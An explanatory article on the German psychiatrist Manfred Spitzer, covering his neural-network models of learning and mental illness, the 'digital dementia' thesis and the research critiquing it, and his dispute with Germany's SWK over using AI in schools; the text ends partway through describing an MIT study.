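# Manfred Spitzer on artificial intelligence and digital media

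## Manfred Spitzer and his model of the learning brain

Manfred Spitzer (born 1958) is a German psychiatrist and neuroscientist who spent most of his career at Ulm University, and he is one of Germany's best-known critics of digital media. He reached a mass audience in 2012 with *Digitale Demenz* ("digital dementia"), a bestseller in which he argued that screens damage mental development, and he now wants artificial intelligence kept out of school teaching. In the 1990s he worked with neural networks, systems of simple connected units that learn from examples by changing the strengths of their connections, and used them as models of the mind and its disorders. Today's AI systems are much larger networks of the same general kind, and Spitzer published a book about them in 2023. His warnings about screens and AI both draw on a view of learning that he took from the early networks.

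### Career and publications

Spitzer holds a diploma in psychology and doctorates in medicine and philosophy. In 1989 he completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in psychiatry. London Speaker Bureau, an agency that offers him as a speaker, states in its profile *Prof. Dr. Dr. Manfred Spitzer* that he was a senior physician at Heidelberg's psychiatric university hospital for seven years and a visiting professor at Harvard and in Oregon. In 1997 he took the chair of psychiatry at Ulm, where he ran the university's psychiatric hospital from its opening in 1998. According to an OECD biography, his research lies between cognitive neuroscience and the study of psychiatric symptoms, and uses brain imaging, recordings of the brain's electrical responses and magnetic stimulation. In 2004 he founded a centre at Ulm, the Transferzentrum für Neurowissenschaften und Lernen,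 to apply brain research to teaching.

He no longer holds the Ulm posts. Universität Ulm's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) lists him among that year's retirements, and his former hospital's web page, Uniklinik Ulm's *Psychiatry and Psychotherapy III*, gives Robert Christian Wolf as medical director.

Much of his fame comes from his work outside the university. He presented about 200 episodes of *Geist und Gehirn* ("mind and brain") on Bavarian educational television, and his popular books include *Cyberkrank!* (2015), on the health effects of digital life, and *Einsamkeit* (2018), on loneliness. He also edits *Nervenheilkunde*, a journal for neurologists and psychiatrists published eleven times a year. Nervenheilkunde's *Impressum* (2025), or masthead, lists him as sole "Herausgeber" (editor), with four colleagues responsible for the neurology and psychiatry sections.

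That role matters when weighing what he writes about AI, because most of his articles on the subject are editorials in this journal. Spitzer (2023), in *ChatGPT*, asked whether the chatbot was a passing trend or a revolution; *Künstliche Intelligenz – Politik und Sicherheit* (2023) dealt with politics and security, and *KI in der Schule* (2025) with schools. All three are labelled "Editorial". There are exceptions, such as an article by Spitzer (2022) that touches on computers in mathematics and ran in his regular column. The editorials are opinion pieces in a publication he helps to run. They cite research that readers can look up, but editorials ordinarily don't go through the outside review that research papers do. Appearing in a medical journal therefore adds little support to a claim beyond what the cited studies provide.

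### How a network learns

*Geist im Netz* ("mind in the net"; Spitzer, 1996) introduced general German readers to connectionism, the view that networks of simple units, rather than stored rules, can explain mental abilities. MIT Press published the English edition, *The mind within the net*, in 1999. The book avoids mathematics, though the basic mechanism needs only multiplication and addition.

A unit receives signals from other units over its connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that measures how strongly one unit affects the other. Spitzer calls these connections synapses, after the junctions between nerve cells. Plunkett explains in *Some Basic Principles of Neural Computation* that a weakly active unit can still have a large effect if the connection is strong. Weights can be negative. In the simplest case, the receiving unit multiplies each incoming signal by its weight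 and adds up the results.

Suppose a unit has three inputs with the values 1, 0 and 1, and weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Its output is

(1 × 0.2) + (0 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.1) = 0.3.

Suppose also that the target output for this pattern is 1, so the unit's error is 0.7. The delta rule, one of the learning procedures for simple networks in Bechtel (2002), *Connectionism and the mind*, changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times the input on that connection. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight of a connection whose input is 1 grows by 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35.

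| Input | Old weight | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | +0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | +0.35 | 0.45 |

When the same pattern is presented again, the output is 0.55 + 0.45 = 1.0, which matches the target. It gets there in one step only because, with these numbers, each of the two active connections makes up half the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the output would rise more slowly, to 0.44 after one pass and about 0.92 after ten.

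Slow learning is useful because the same connections serve many patterns, so training on one pattern also changes the output for others. Before this training, the pattern 0, 1, 1 would have given an output of 0.6. Afterwards it gives 0.95, although the unit was never trained on it. Such a change can be a useful generalisation or a mistake that later examples have to correct.

The middle connection's weight is unchanged because its input was silent, and under the delta rule no error, however large, can alter a weight in that case. The same is true of an alternative rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which uses no target and strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. How closely either rule matches living tissue is a separate question. LibreTexts' *Computer Models and Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* says only that learning and experience "are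 presumed" to modify the brain's synapses in a similar way.

### Representation and damage

A network with a single layer of weights cannot learn every task. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Spitzer (2023) illustrates this with two input units connected directly to one output unit. He invites readers to work out in their heads which weights would produce an "exclusive or", where the output unit fires only when exactly one input is active. No weights will do this. The output unit fires when its total input exceeds a threshold, which cannot be below zero, or the unit would fire with no input. Each input alone must exceed the threshold, so both together exceed it by even more, and the unit fires when it should not.

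His solution is an extra unit in the middle. It receives both inputs and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both are active. Its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, so it fires when a single active input sends it +1. When both inputs are active, they send +2 and the middle unit sends −2, so the sum is zero and the output unit does not fire.

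The middle unit now represents "both at once", which neither input signals by itself. Spitzer set the weights by hand here, but networks can also develop such units through training. He illustrates this with a network that plays Little Red Riding Hood, adapted from a model that Jones and Hoskins published in 1987. It has to respond suitably to the characters of the tale, and three middle units are enough. With only two, Spitzer writes, training might with some luck produce one unit for "approach" and one for "avoid", but the network could no longer distinguish between the different ways of approaching the grandmother and the woodcutter. The number of middle units limits how fine the network's distinctions can be.

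Larger networks spread each piece of information over many units, a principle known as distributed coding. The *American Journal of Psychiatry*'s review of the English edition, *The Mind Within the Net*, singled out an example from vision. A simulation by Sejnowski and colleagues suggested that cells in the first visual area of the cortex, which seem to be edge detectors because they respond to edges and bars, may work together to reconstruct the three-dimensional shape of objects from light and shade. Testing cells one at a time could not reveal this function.

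Distributed coding also explains what engineers call graceful degradation. A conventional computer crashes when part of it fails, but Spitzer writes in *Künstliche Intelligenz* that a brain or a neural network can lose 50 to 70 per cent of itself and still work surprisingly well, because no single unit holds anything indispensable. This applies to large networks with a lot of redundancy and much less to small ones. The exclusive-or network fails as soon as its middle unit is removed, because it then fires when both inputs are active. In a brain, the effect also depends on where the damage is, and even a small stroke can take away speech.

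### Networks as models of mental illness

Neural networks also interested psychiatrists, who by the 1990s had precise descriptions of symptoms and a fast-growing knowledge of nerve cells but little to connect the two. A review of another book on the subject, *Fundamentals of Neural Network Modeling*, described the gap between a psychiatric symptom and a subtype of dopamine receptor. A network offered a level in between. A researcher could build one, disturb it in a specified way and see whether its errors resembled those of patients.

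Spitzer credits Ralph Hoffman at Yale with making the connection for hallucinations in 1988, and Jonathan Cohen and David Servan-Schreiber in Pittsburgh with making it in 1990 for formal thought disorder, in which a patient's speech loses its ordinary coherence. His own papers on delusion (1995) and thought disorder (1997) followed. Ruppin, Reggia and Horn also published *A neural model of delusions and hallucinations in schizophrenia* in 1995. One idea behind models of hallucination is that a network whose units feed back on one another can settle into a stored pattern. If this happens with little or no outside input, the result is in effect a perception of something that is not there.

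Spitzer modelled thought disorder with a network of word meanings. Activity at one word spreads to its neighbours, from "lion" to "tiger" and on to "stripes". If it spreads too far or too fast, remote associations enter speech. The model predicts that a person should recognise a word faster after an indirectly related one. Later recordings of brain activity partly supported this. The effect of indirectly related words was larger in patients with thought disorder than in healthy people 300 to 400 milliseconds after the word appeared, and about equal a tenth of a second later. Activity therefore seems to spread further in these patients at first. This is decent support for a model of one symptom, but it does not show what causes the illness.

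### From plasticity to a rule about learning

The part of the book most relevant to Spitzer's later career concerns neuroplasticity, the way the brain's connections change through use. He drew on work by Michael Merzenich and colleagues with monkeys and with people who had cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve directly. The signals from an implant are strange to an adult brain, yet patients can learn to understand speech through them. The cortex keeps reorganising itself throughout life in response to the input it receives.

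Spitzer's media criticism has roots in the network research, from which he was already drawing practical lessons years before *Digitale Demenz*. A Czech review of the 2000 edition, *Geist im Netz*, recommended the book to schools and retirement homes for its new perspective on television programmes and computer games.

Spitzer has since applied the lesson to AI. In *Digitale Medien bewirken ein höheres Demenzrisiko im Alter*, he told Moroder that nobody learns the violin or football by watching other people play, and that anyone who wants to learn to think must likewise do the thinking. He had just called AI a new tool that helps experts work better.

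The comparison rests on the idle connection in the worked example. Weights change through the activity that passes over them, so the brain learns only by doing the processing itself. This account of the mechanism is hard to dispute, and it is compatible with the learner getting a great deal of help. The unit in the example improved only because something outside it supplied the target. A pupil who attempts a problem and then receives a correction from a teacher or a machine is in much the same position, unlike a pupil who receives the answer instead of attempting the problem.

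Whether a given device reduces the amount of processing is a separate, empirical question, so Spitzer's premise could be entirely right and his verdict on a particular technology still wrong. A pocket calculator that takes over long division may leave a pupil thinking less, or it may free half the lesson for harder problems. Even the football spectator is processing something, and probably gets better at reading the game. Judging a device requires knowing which mental work it takes over and what its users would otherwise have been doing, and only observing actual users can show this.

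The premise also supports a worry about children who never acquire a skill better than one about adults who lose it. In the example, the unused weight stayed at 0.5. The model produces decline only if one adds something, such as a gradual decay of unused connections or new learning that overwrites the old. The plasticity research makes this somewhat plausible, since cortex that loses its usual input can take on other work. But the loss of input after an amputation, for example, is total and permanent. An evening in front of a screen is a much milder change, and applying the findings to it requires separate evidence.

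When Spitzer began, the models consisted of a few dozen connected neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain, and he saw them as a tool for understanding that brain. In the foreword to his 2023 book, he admits that he did not foresee computational psychiatry becoming a proper branch of his field. He adds that he would never have dreamed that such networks would become the business model of the world's richest companies.

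## The claim that digital media harm the mind, and its critics

In *Digitale Demenz*, Spitzer applied his view of learning to a whole lifetime. He argued that young people who leave their mental work to screens build up less capacity and will therefore develop dementia earlier. He calls this decline, or failure to develop, "digital dementia", which is not a recognised diagnosis.

### The argument of *Digitale Demenz*

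Spitzer took the term "digital dementia" from South Korea. He told Moroder that doctors there were seeing more and more young adults with poor memory and concentration and blunted emotions, which they attributed to heavy use of information technology. In *Zehn Jahre Digitale Demenz*, an editorial looking back on the book, Spitzer (2022) cites a 2007 article in the *Korea Times* newspaper for the term. A newspaper article is thin support for a new illness, and the Korean reports concerned how young people were functioning at the time, whereas Spitzer's main claim is about what will happen to them half a century later.

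He sets out that claim as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Digital screen media impair the development and education of young people.
2. The most important modifiable protection against dementia is the level of education a person reaches by early adulthood.
3. Excessive use of screens in youth therefore makes dementia in old age more likely.

The first premise rests on the idea of cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool. According to a summary of the book by DocCheck, a medical website, the brain works like a muscle that grows with use and wastes away without it. Spitzer's example is London taxi drivers, who memorise the city and have a larger hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory for places. In his view, computers are unsuitable for learning because they take over mental work.

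The second premise depends on cognitive reserve, the capacity, built up by education and mental activity, to keep functioning despite brain damage. Spitzer explained it to Moroder by comparing a walker coming down from a sand dune, who soon reaches sea level, with one coming down from Mount Everest, who can descend for a long time and still be high up. For example, if dementia became apparent when mental capacity fell below 60 points on some scale, and everyone lost one point a year from the age of 50, a person who started with 80 points would reach the threshold at age 70, and a person who started with 90 would reach it at age 80.

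Spitzer cites direct evidence for this premise from a Danish study of 477,421 men, in which those with less than ten years of education had 34 per cent more dementia than those with more than thirteen. The difference shrank to 12 per cent once the researchers adjusted for the men's ability test results at 18. Much of the apparent protection may therefore come from ability rather than schooling, though early schooling also shapes ability at 18. Spitzer also quotes a 2020 review by Lövdén and colleagues, who found that education has a negligible association with the speed of mental decline in old age. People with more education start from a higher level, as in the example. Education is probably not the most important modifiable factor. In 2020 the *Lancet* commission on dementia, on which Spitzer relies, attributed 7 per cent of cases to low education and 8 per cent to hearing loss.

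Spitzer's best evidence for the first premise is a randomised experiment at the US military academy in West Point. Students in classes without computers learned more than students in classes with them, and because students were assigned to the classes by chance, the difference can be attributed to the computers. But the experiment covered one course for young adults, and the premise is about how far children get in their education. Spitzer also cites a Canadian study that tested children at two, three and five. More screen time at one age preceded weaker development at the next, but the researchers did not find that weaker development preceded more screen time. That makes it less likely that slower children simply watch more, though a change at home, such as a parent falling ill, could still have affected both screen time and development.

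The conclusion is an inference. Nobody has yet been able to follow people from childhood screen use to dementia, since a child who was five when the book appeared will turn 65 in 2072. Spitzer acknowledges that long-term results cannot be available for about fifty years, but has written that one need not wait for them to be worried. Early in his 2022 editorial, he writes that both premises "were factually proven" in 2012, but towards the end he describes the case as having been derived rather hypothetically from basic research. The second description fits the first premise better, because most of the studies of children he now cites came after 2012.

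Spitzer also describes several ways digital media could lead to dementia that do not involve education. According to DocCheck's summary of his argument, screens deprive young people of sleep, and lack of sleep contributes to obesity and diabetes, which damage blood vessels in the brain. Digital addiction also goes together with depression, which raises levels of stress hormones that kill nerve cells. The later steps in this argument are fairly conventional medicine, but the first steps, from screens to lost sleep and depression, are doubtful. For depression, Spitzer cites a study of 452 Korean adolescents in which internet addiction and depression occurred together, but unhappy teenagers may also retreat to their screens. Dolan (2025), in *Study of 292,000 children*, reports on a meta-analysis that combined the results of 117 longitudinal studies. More screen use slightly predicted later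 emotional or behavioural difficulties, and such difficulties also predicted more screen use.

### The later books

Spitzer had already written a book about screens, mostly television, in 2005. *Digitale Demenz* extended the case to computers and the internet and concentrated on thinking and child development. *Cyberkrank!* (2015) shifted the emphasis to mental illness, above all anxiety, depression and addiction, which Spitzer attributes to excessive use of digital media. In *Die Smartphone-Epidemie* (2018) he turned to smartphones, by then the device teenagers used most, and also warned of dangers to education and society as a whole. By his own count, the four books contain more than 3,000 references.

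His claims became more specific with the smartphone. In one study he cites, people did worse on tests of mental performance when their phone lay silent on the desk than when it was in another room. He equates the loss with the gap in average IQ between pupils at a *Gymnasium*, Germany's academic secondary school, and a *Realschule*, the intermediate one. Even taken at face value, the result is evidence of distraction while the phone is within reach, not of lasting damage.

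His age limits are also much stricter than the usual advice to cut down. In 2018 he said that young people should not have smartphones without supervision until they are 18, and he told Moroder that no media at all would be best for children up to 14.

### The reception in 2012

*Digitale Demenz* topped the German bestseller list and, according to its publisher, was translated into 17 languages. Reviewers were mostly hostile. DocCheck quotes Werner Bartens of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, who found the reasoning so bizarre and superficial, and the references so distorted, that even ardent supporters of Spitzer's ideas should struggle to follow him. The journalist Harald Staun mocked Spitzer's advice that doubters should google the term. It had produced about 8,000 German results before publication and 1,040,000 afterwards, and Staun joked that the book must have made a great many people ill.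 Anitra Eggler, who had written a book about the harm done by e-mail, agreed that being constantly online was bad for people but thought common sense was enough to show it.

Spitzer remembers a great deal of abuse, including death threats. He also reports a more serious objection from psychologists, neuroscientists and journalists, who said that no data linked digital media use to dementia. The critics were right about this, and he has never produced such data for people who grew up with screens. Bartens's charge of distorted references was harder for readers to judge, because they had to compare the book with the research.

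### The exchange in *Psychologische Rundschau*

In *Digitale Demenz?* (2014), the psychologists Appel and Schreiner started from Spitzer's sentence that digital media make people "fat, stupid, aggressive, lonely, ill and unhappy". They picked nine popular claims of this kind and looked up the existing meta-analyses on each. Single studies on these questions contradict one another, so an author who chooses among them can support almost any conclusion. Meta-analysts also make choices, but they have to state them.

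The table gives their main figures. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. In the rows on contact, loneliness and well-being, a negative sign means that more internet use goes with a worse outcome. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. With a *d* of 0.35, the average learner in the better group would score higher than about 64 per cent of the other group.

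| Disputed claim | Pooled result | Who has the better of it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet use reduces contact with friends and family | r = −0.02; 0.01 without one outlying study | Appel and Schreiner |
| It reduces political and civic engagement | r = 0.07, towards more engagement | Appel and Schreiner |
| It makes people lonely | r = −0.02, not significant | Appel and Schreiner |
| It lowers well-being | r = −0.05 for depression and for life satisfaction | Spitzer on direction, his critics on size |
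| Screens make children fat | r = 0.08 for television; 0.13 for computer games, not significant | Spitzer on television; open for computers |
| Computers do not improve teaching | d = 0.35 for mixed teaching; 0.05 for online only | Appel and Schreiner, mainly for adults |
| Learning games do not work | d = 0.53 for learning English | Appel and Schreiner |
| Computers make writing worse | d = 0.41 towards better texts | Appel and Schreiner on text quality |
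| Violent games make players aggressive | r = 0.24 for aggressive behaviour | Spitzer |

Spitzer replied in the same journal with *Über vermeintliche neue Erkenntnisse zu den Risiken und Nebenwirkungen digitaler Informationstechnik* (2015). He cited newer individual studies, which he considered a better guide than the meta-analyses. Appel and Schreiner (2015) went through his reply point by point in *Leben in einer digitalen Welt*.

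On social contact, Spitzer relied on a survey of girls aged eight to twelve and concluded that time with digital media displaces real encounters. The study was correlational, so it could not by itself show that one thing causes the other, and its authors had warned against reading it causally. On engagement, he cited trends in society but no study connecting them with media use. On loneliness, he wrongly described a correlation from a meta-analysis as significant. The same meta-analysis does contain a significant figure of −0.04, for loneliness and three other measures of well-being combined, and he may have confused the two.

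Spitzer's position on depression and weight is stronger. There is an association with depression, but the correlation of −0.05 accounts for only 0.25 per cent of the variation. The correlation between television and overweight reaches 0.19 in children up to the age of six, which is not trivial. The data on computer games came from only six samples.

The results on teaching need careful interpretation because nearly all the participants in the comparison of online, mixed and ordinary teaching were adults, and those learning online often spent more time on the material. Spitzer conceded, citing a study of sixth-graders he had co-authored, that mathematics software can help when it is embedded in ordinary lessons. This is difficult to reconcile with a general claim that computers are useless for learning. He also cited an evaluation of school laptops which found that pupils with laptops tended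 to be less attentive. Appel and Schreiner pointed out that he had left out two other results of the same evaluation. The laptop pupils had a more positive attitude to school, and those in the two less academic school types made more progress in German.

Spitzer and his critics partly addressed different questions about writing. The meta-analysis compared the quality of texts that pupils wrote by hand and on a computer. Spitzer's evidence concerned learning to read Chinese, where handwriting seems to help. His critics doubted that this applied to alphabets, but the reference list of Spitzer's reply also includes a comparison of handwriting and typing among preschool children learning letters. It is therefore still unclear whether small children should learn letters by hand, even if older pupils lose nothing by typing their essays.

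On violent games, Appel and Schreiner largely agreed with Spitzer but noted that some meta-analyses had found weaker or opposite results. Spitzer defended the importance of small effects by comparing them with the effect of smoking on lung cancer. Appel and Schreiner called the comparison cynical, which does not answer it. A small effect can matter a good deal if it is real and reaches millions of people. But the argument helps only when research has first established a causal effect.

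The critics have the stronger case on most points, and they support the charge of selective quotation with examples. They also object to Spitzer's whole method. He had cited a study of macaques in which brain regions for social behaviour grew with social interaction, but they point out that the same study could be used to argue that having many Facebook friends makes those regions grow.

Much of the research behind the review, however, is older than the smartphone; the studies of social contact, for example, go up to 2003. More importantly, none of the nine claims is about dementia or cognitive reserve. Appel and Schreiner left out questions without a meta-analysis, such as whether satellite navigation weakens people's sense of direction, so they hardly addressed the book's central argument, about offloading. Döring (2014), in *Psychische Folgen der Internetnutzung*, disputed the same sentence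 of Spitzer's and concluded that whether the internet does harm or good depends largely on the person, the situation and the surroundings.

### Older adults who use technology

A decade later, Benge and Scullin (2025) tested the digital dementia hypothesis more directly in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*. They compared it with a rival they call technological reserve, which holds that digital tools encourage behaviour that preserves the mind. They found 136 suitable studies of people over 50 and could pool 57 of them, with 411,430 participants who were on average 69 years old at the start. Some studies measured technology use and cognition once, while others followed people for 1 to 18 years, about six on average.

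Users of computers, smartphones or the internet had 0.42 times the odds of cognitive impairment of non-users. If 20 in every 100 non-users were impaired, between 9 and 10 in every 100 users would be. Users also had a 26 per cent lower rate of cognitive decline over time. None of the 57 studies linked technology use to a higher risk of dementia.

The association is large, but at least part of it probably arises because cognitive ability affects technology use. Learning to use a new device demands quick thinking and a good working memory. According to *The Critical Moderating Role of Cognitive Function in Digital Inclusion*, earlier research found that these abilities significantly predict whether older adults take up technology. People whose memory is beginning to fail may never buy a smartphone, or may stop using the one they have. Following people over time only partly solves this problem,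 since dementia develops slowly and six years may be too short to exclude those already in its early stages.

Wealth and education could also explain some of the difference. The association remained after statistical adjustment for such factors, but in their summary for policymakers, *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (2026), Benge and Scullin count only 15 studies that controlled for socio-economic status. They still write there that technology "likely supports cognitive health", although in the original article they were more cautious and called for further work on the direction of cause.

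The participants' age matters most for Spitzer's main argument, because they first used computers as adults, after they had finished school and largely built up their reserve. His first premise is about children whose education suffers, so it cannot be tested on a 69-year-old who learned to read, calculate and find the way without a computer. Spitzer himself mentions, in a footnote, an American study in which sitting in front of a television raised the risk of dementia but sitting in front of a computer did not.

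The results do count against the book's broader claim that brains deteriorate whenever machines take over their work. If relying on machines in everyday life seriously harmed adults' brains, some sign of it should have appeared among the 400,000 adults studied. Spitzer can still argue that children are different, but he would need evidence from children to support that.

### Children

*Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent synthesis, combined 153 longitudinal studies of children and adolescents. It separated social media from video games and other digital media instead of combining them all as screen time. Heavier social media use was associated with slightly lower academic achievement (r = −0.07). Video game use was associated with slightly better attention and executive function, the ability to plan and control one's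 own behaviour (r = 0.10).

The first result weakly supports Spitzer's premise. A correlation of −0.07 accounts for about half a per cent of the differences in achievement, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the poor-quality studies. Only about a fifth of the effects in the whole analysis were adjusted for how the children had been doing at the start. The second result contradicts him, at least for attention, although the same analysis links games with aggression (r = 0.16), as he would expect.

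Zheng, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Associations of Sleep, Screen Time, and Extracurricular Activities With Cognitive Development*, did control for the starting point. They tested 7,043 American children at about ten and again two years later, and adjusted for family income and parents' education. Each additional daily hour of watching programmes or videos was associated with a 0.22-point smaller gain on an attention test, about 4 per cent of the average two-year gain of 5.8 points. For each daily hour of social media, the gain was 0.50 points smaller, though the children averaged only six minutes a day at age ten. Gaming made no significant difference to attention. *Associations of adolescent social media use trajectories with spatial and verbal memory*, an analysis of the same American cohort, similarly found lower scores on a word-learning test among children whose social media use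 was rising.

These data are better than those Spitzer had in 2012, and they somewhat support his claim. But Zheng and colleagues also found smaller cognitive gains among children who did more physical activity. That finding more likely reflects unmeasured differences between children and families than harm from exercise, and the same may be true of the results for screens.

In younger children, the link with screen time depends on the ability measured. *Associations Between Early Screen Exposure and Neurocognitive Outcomes in Children*, a review of 43 studies of two- to five-year-olds, found the most consistent associations for language. More screen exposure commonly went with a smaller vocabulary and weaker communication, but the link was weaker or absent when an adult watched with the child or the content was educational. This makes sense if solitary viewing replaces conversation. A meta-analysis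 of 15 studies of children under six, described in *Physical activity, sedentary behavior, and cognitive function in children and adolescents*, found no significant overall link between screen time and executive function.

None of this shows at what age the risk ends. Teague and colleagues found a stronger association between social media and depression at ages 12 to 15 than at 6 to 11. That is some reason for caution in early adolescence, but it does not justify banning all media until 14 or unsupervised smartphones until 18.

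A small effect on learning would have an even smaller effect on dementia in old age. Suppose heavy screen use pushed one pupil in twenty from the highest of the Danish education groups to the lowest, a far larger effect than any of these studies suggests. With 34 per cent more dementia in the lowest group, the rate among all heavy users would rise by 0.05 × 34, or 1.7 per cent. With the adjusted figure of 12 per cent, it would rise by 0.6 per cent. Effects on sleep, weight and depression could add to this, but these figures are far below the four- to sixfold increase in dementia that a Canadian group predicted in 2022 for the generation that grew up with smartphones. Spitzer presents that prediction as a sign that his thesis has reached the scientific mainstream.

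## Whether AI should be used in schools

Spitzer extended his case against screens to artificial intelligence once pupils could use it to write their essays. In the editorial *KI in der Schule* (2025), he concludes that schools must teach pupils about AI and prevent its misuse, but must not use it. He does welcome AI at work, above all in medicine.

### The case for keeping AI out

The editorial starts from Spitzer's premise that the brain learns only by doing the processing itself, so a pupil who has a chatbot write a text has practised nothing. He remarks that schools don't "integrate" cars into sports lessons, because cars take over the movement. He worries most about writing. Putting a long thought on paper is harder than having it, and he considers writing it down an important form of thinking.

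His other argument is about cheating. In a British survey he cites, 92 per cent of 1,041 undergraduates used AI, up from 66 per cent a year earlier, and just under 20 per cent had put AI-generated text directly into their work. Teachers can rarely prove that a student has done this. Companies sell software that detects machine-written text, and other software that adds mistakes and rare words so the text passes as human.

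Spitzer also quotes Clay Shirky, a vice-provost at New York University. Shirky's office had encouraged students to use chatbots for practice tests, new ideas and feedback, hoping they would then give up the lazy uses, but they did not. Even good students who seemed to enjoy the subject stopped working out for themselves what they wanted to say. This is one administrator's testimony about university students, but it is the evidence in the editorial that counts most against relying on guidance alone.

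Cheating is a better argument for changing examinations than for banning AI from lessons. Pupils can use a chatbot for homework even if the school bans it in class, and a teacher who uses one in lessons can still set a handwritten examination. Spitzer himself favours supervised, handwritten essays and more oral examinations.

### Experts and learners

Spitzer praises AI but wants it kept out of schools because he distinguishes between experts and learners. A radiologist's job is to produce a correct finding, so the patient benefits if a machine helps. The purpose of a pupil's essay is what the pupil gains by writing it, so a chatbot that supplies the text defeats that purpose, even if the text is better.

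Experts can also check what an AI produces. In his 2023 editorial on ChatGPT, Spitzer writes that specialists can even make use of hallucinations, the false or invented statements that a large language model presents as fact. (A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language.) For example, researchers have let networks invent proteins, made them in the laboratory and confirmed that they worked. Laypeople cannot check output in this way. For the same reason, Spitzer told Moroder that there is no such thing as "media literacy", a general ability to tell true from false. People need knowledge of the subject, which they acquire in education from nursery school to university.

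The distinction between experts and learners is sound, but it is not a distinction between adults and children. A sixteen-year-old who spells well loses little by letting software correct the typing errors in a chemistry report. A junior doctor who has only read scans with AI may never learn to read them without it. Applied consistently, the distinction would restrict AI in parts of medical training and allow it in school for tasks that pupils have already mastered.

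### The SWK's case for guided use

The Ständige Wissenschaftliche Kommission (SWK), a body of 16 education researchers that advises Germany's state education ministers, had already reached a different conclusion. Its *Large Language Models und ihre Potenziale im Bildungssystem*, which Spitzer dates to 2023, appeared in January 2024. It starts from a premise close to Spitzer's, that pupils learn only when they actively work on the material.

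The SWK expects that language models could help with this by encouraging pupils to think (cognitive activation), develop ideas further (elaboration) and work together (collaboration). A chatbot can, for example, explain a difficult passage in simpler language or comment on a draft. The SWK also warns that pupils may have a model produce finished work for them and so outsource the activities that produce learning. It wants them to practise what it calls skilled "co-activity", using the model deliberately as a tool for thinking. It considers a ban "neither appropriate nor realistic", given the technology's potential for learning and its importance to society and the economy.

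The SWK bases its recommendations for each age group on research on writing. At the start of secondary school, most pupils have great difficulty planning, formulating, writing down and revising a text. By the end of lower secondary school, writing has become routine enough to leave them some working memory for planning and revision. They need these skills to judge a text, including one from a machine. The SWK warns that letting a language model take over the writing too early hinders this development or, in the worst case, prevents it.

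| Stage | What the SWK recommends |
|---|---|
| Primary school and start of lower secondary | Largely no language models; build up basic reading and writing |
| First years of use in lower secondary | Very close supervision |
| From year 8 (age 13 to 14) | Consider regular use as a writing aid in all subjects with written work |
| Upper secondary | Varied use, alongside texts written without aids |

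Spitzer rejects all three benefits. He argues that pupils who have ChatGPT write their texts are outsourcing their thinking, which is the exact opposite of activation. That is true of this use, but not of a pupil who writes a draft and then has to answer a chatbot's questions about it.

On elaboration, Spitzer argues against the SWK using its own reservations. The SWK concedes that chatbots have no model of what an individual pupil knows or misunderstands, or of a subject's learning goals and the teaching steps that lead to them. Chatbots also hallucinate and reproduce prejudices. On creativity, Spitzer writes that pupils are not being creative if the AI is doing it for them. These are good objections to giving pupils a general-purpose chatbot, though a developer can fill some of the gaps by building in the curriculum and worked solutions.

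His strongest objection is about collaboration. The SWK never describes how a chatbot would get pupils to work together, and a machine "learning companion" may well replace a human one.

Spitzer also complains that the SWK never justifies its three claims. The SWK does cite research for its account of learning and for the potential of language models. But it admits that there were no reliable findings yet on how the models affect learning, so Spitzer is right that the claims were hopes when the SWK made them.

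Elsewhere he is less fair to the SWK. He quotes its remark that stronger learners in particular can use language models effectively and takes this as its view of who benefits. The SWK calls that an open question and balances the remark with another, that weaker pupils may benefit when a tool makes up for poor spelling and lets them concentrate on content. He suggests that the SWK may think pupils no longer need to learn to write after year 8, although it wants them to keep writing without aids through upper secondary school. He also writes that it would regard a return to supervised handwritten work as a clear step backwards, although it asks schools to keep examinations without aids.

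For children up to about 12, the two sides recommend nearly the same thing. Their real dispute is about teenagers.

### The studies Spitzer cites

Spitzer relies on three studies of AI and thinking. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed and interviewed 666 people and found that frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. The study is correlational, so people who think less critically may turn to AI more often. According to Gerlich, cognitive offloading statistically accounts for the link. Spitzer reports instead that reduced mental engagement accounts for it, but Gerlich points out that offloading does not in itself imply less engagement with a task.

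Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that had been printed twice by mistake. In the new table, education level accounts for about 86 per cent of the variation in how much deep thinking people reported. This is an unusually close relationship for survey data, and it leaves little of that variation for AI use to explain.

The Munich and Augsburg experiment is better evidence. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, randomly assigned 91 university students to ChatGPT 3.5 or Google and asked them to research nanoparticles in sunscreen. The ChatGPT group found the work less demanding and justified its recommendations less well. Spitzer reports this correctly. But the task lasted only 20 minutes, according to PsyPost's *Study finds ChatGPT eases students' cognitive load*, and both groups used a digital tool, so the result cannot support a general case against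 computers in lessons. The researchers' own institutions did not draw Spitzer's conclusion. The Technical University of Munich's summary, *Cognitive Ease at a cost*, advises teachers to guide students in using the tools. Sailer went on to co-write *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schule* (Scheiter, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a research synthesis meant to help schools deal actively with AI.

Spitzer gives most space to an experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people with electrodes while they wrote essays. The participants used ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, with 18 people in each group. After three sessions, 18 participants returned for a fourth, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. The researchers reported that connectivity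 between brain regions was weakest in the ChatGPT group.

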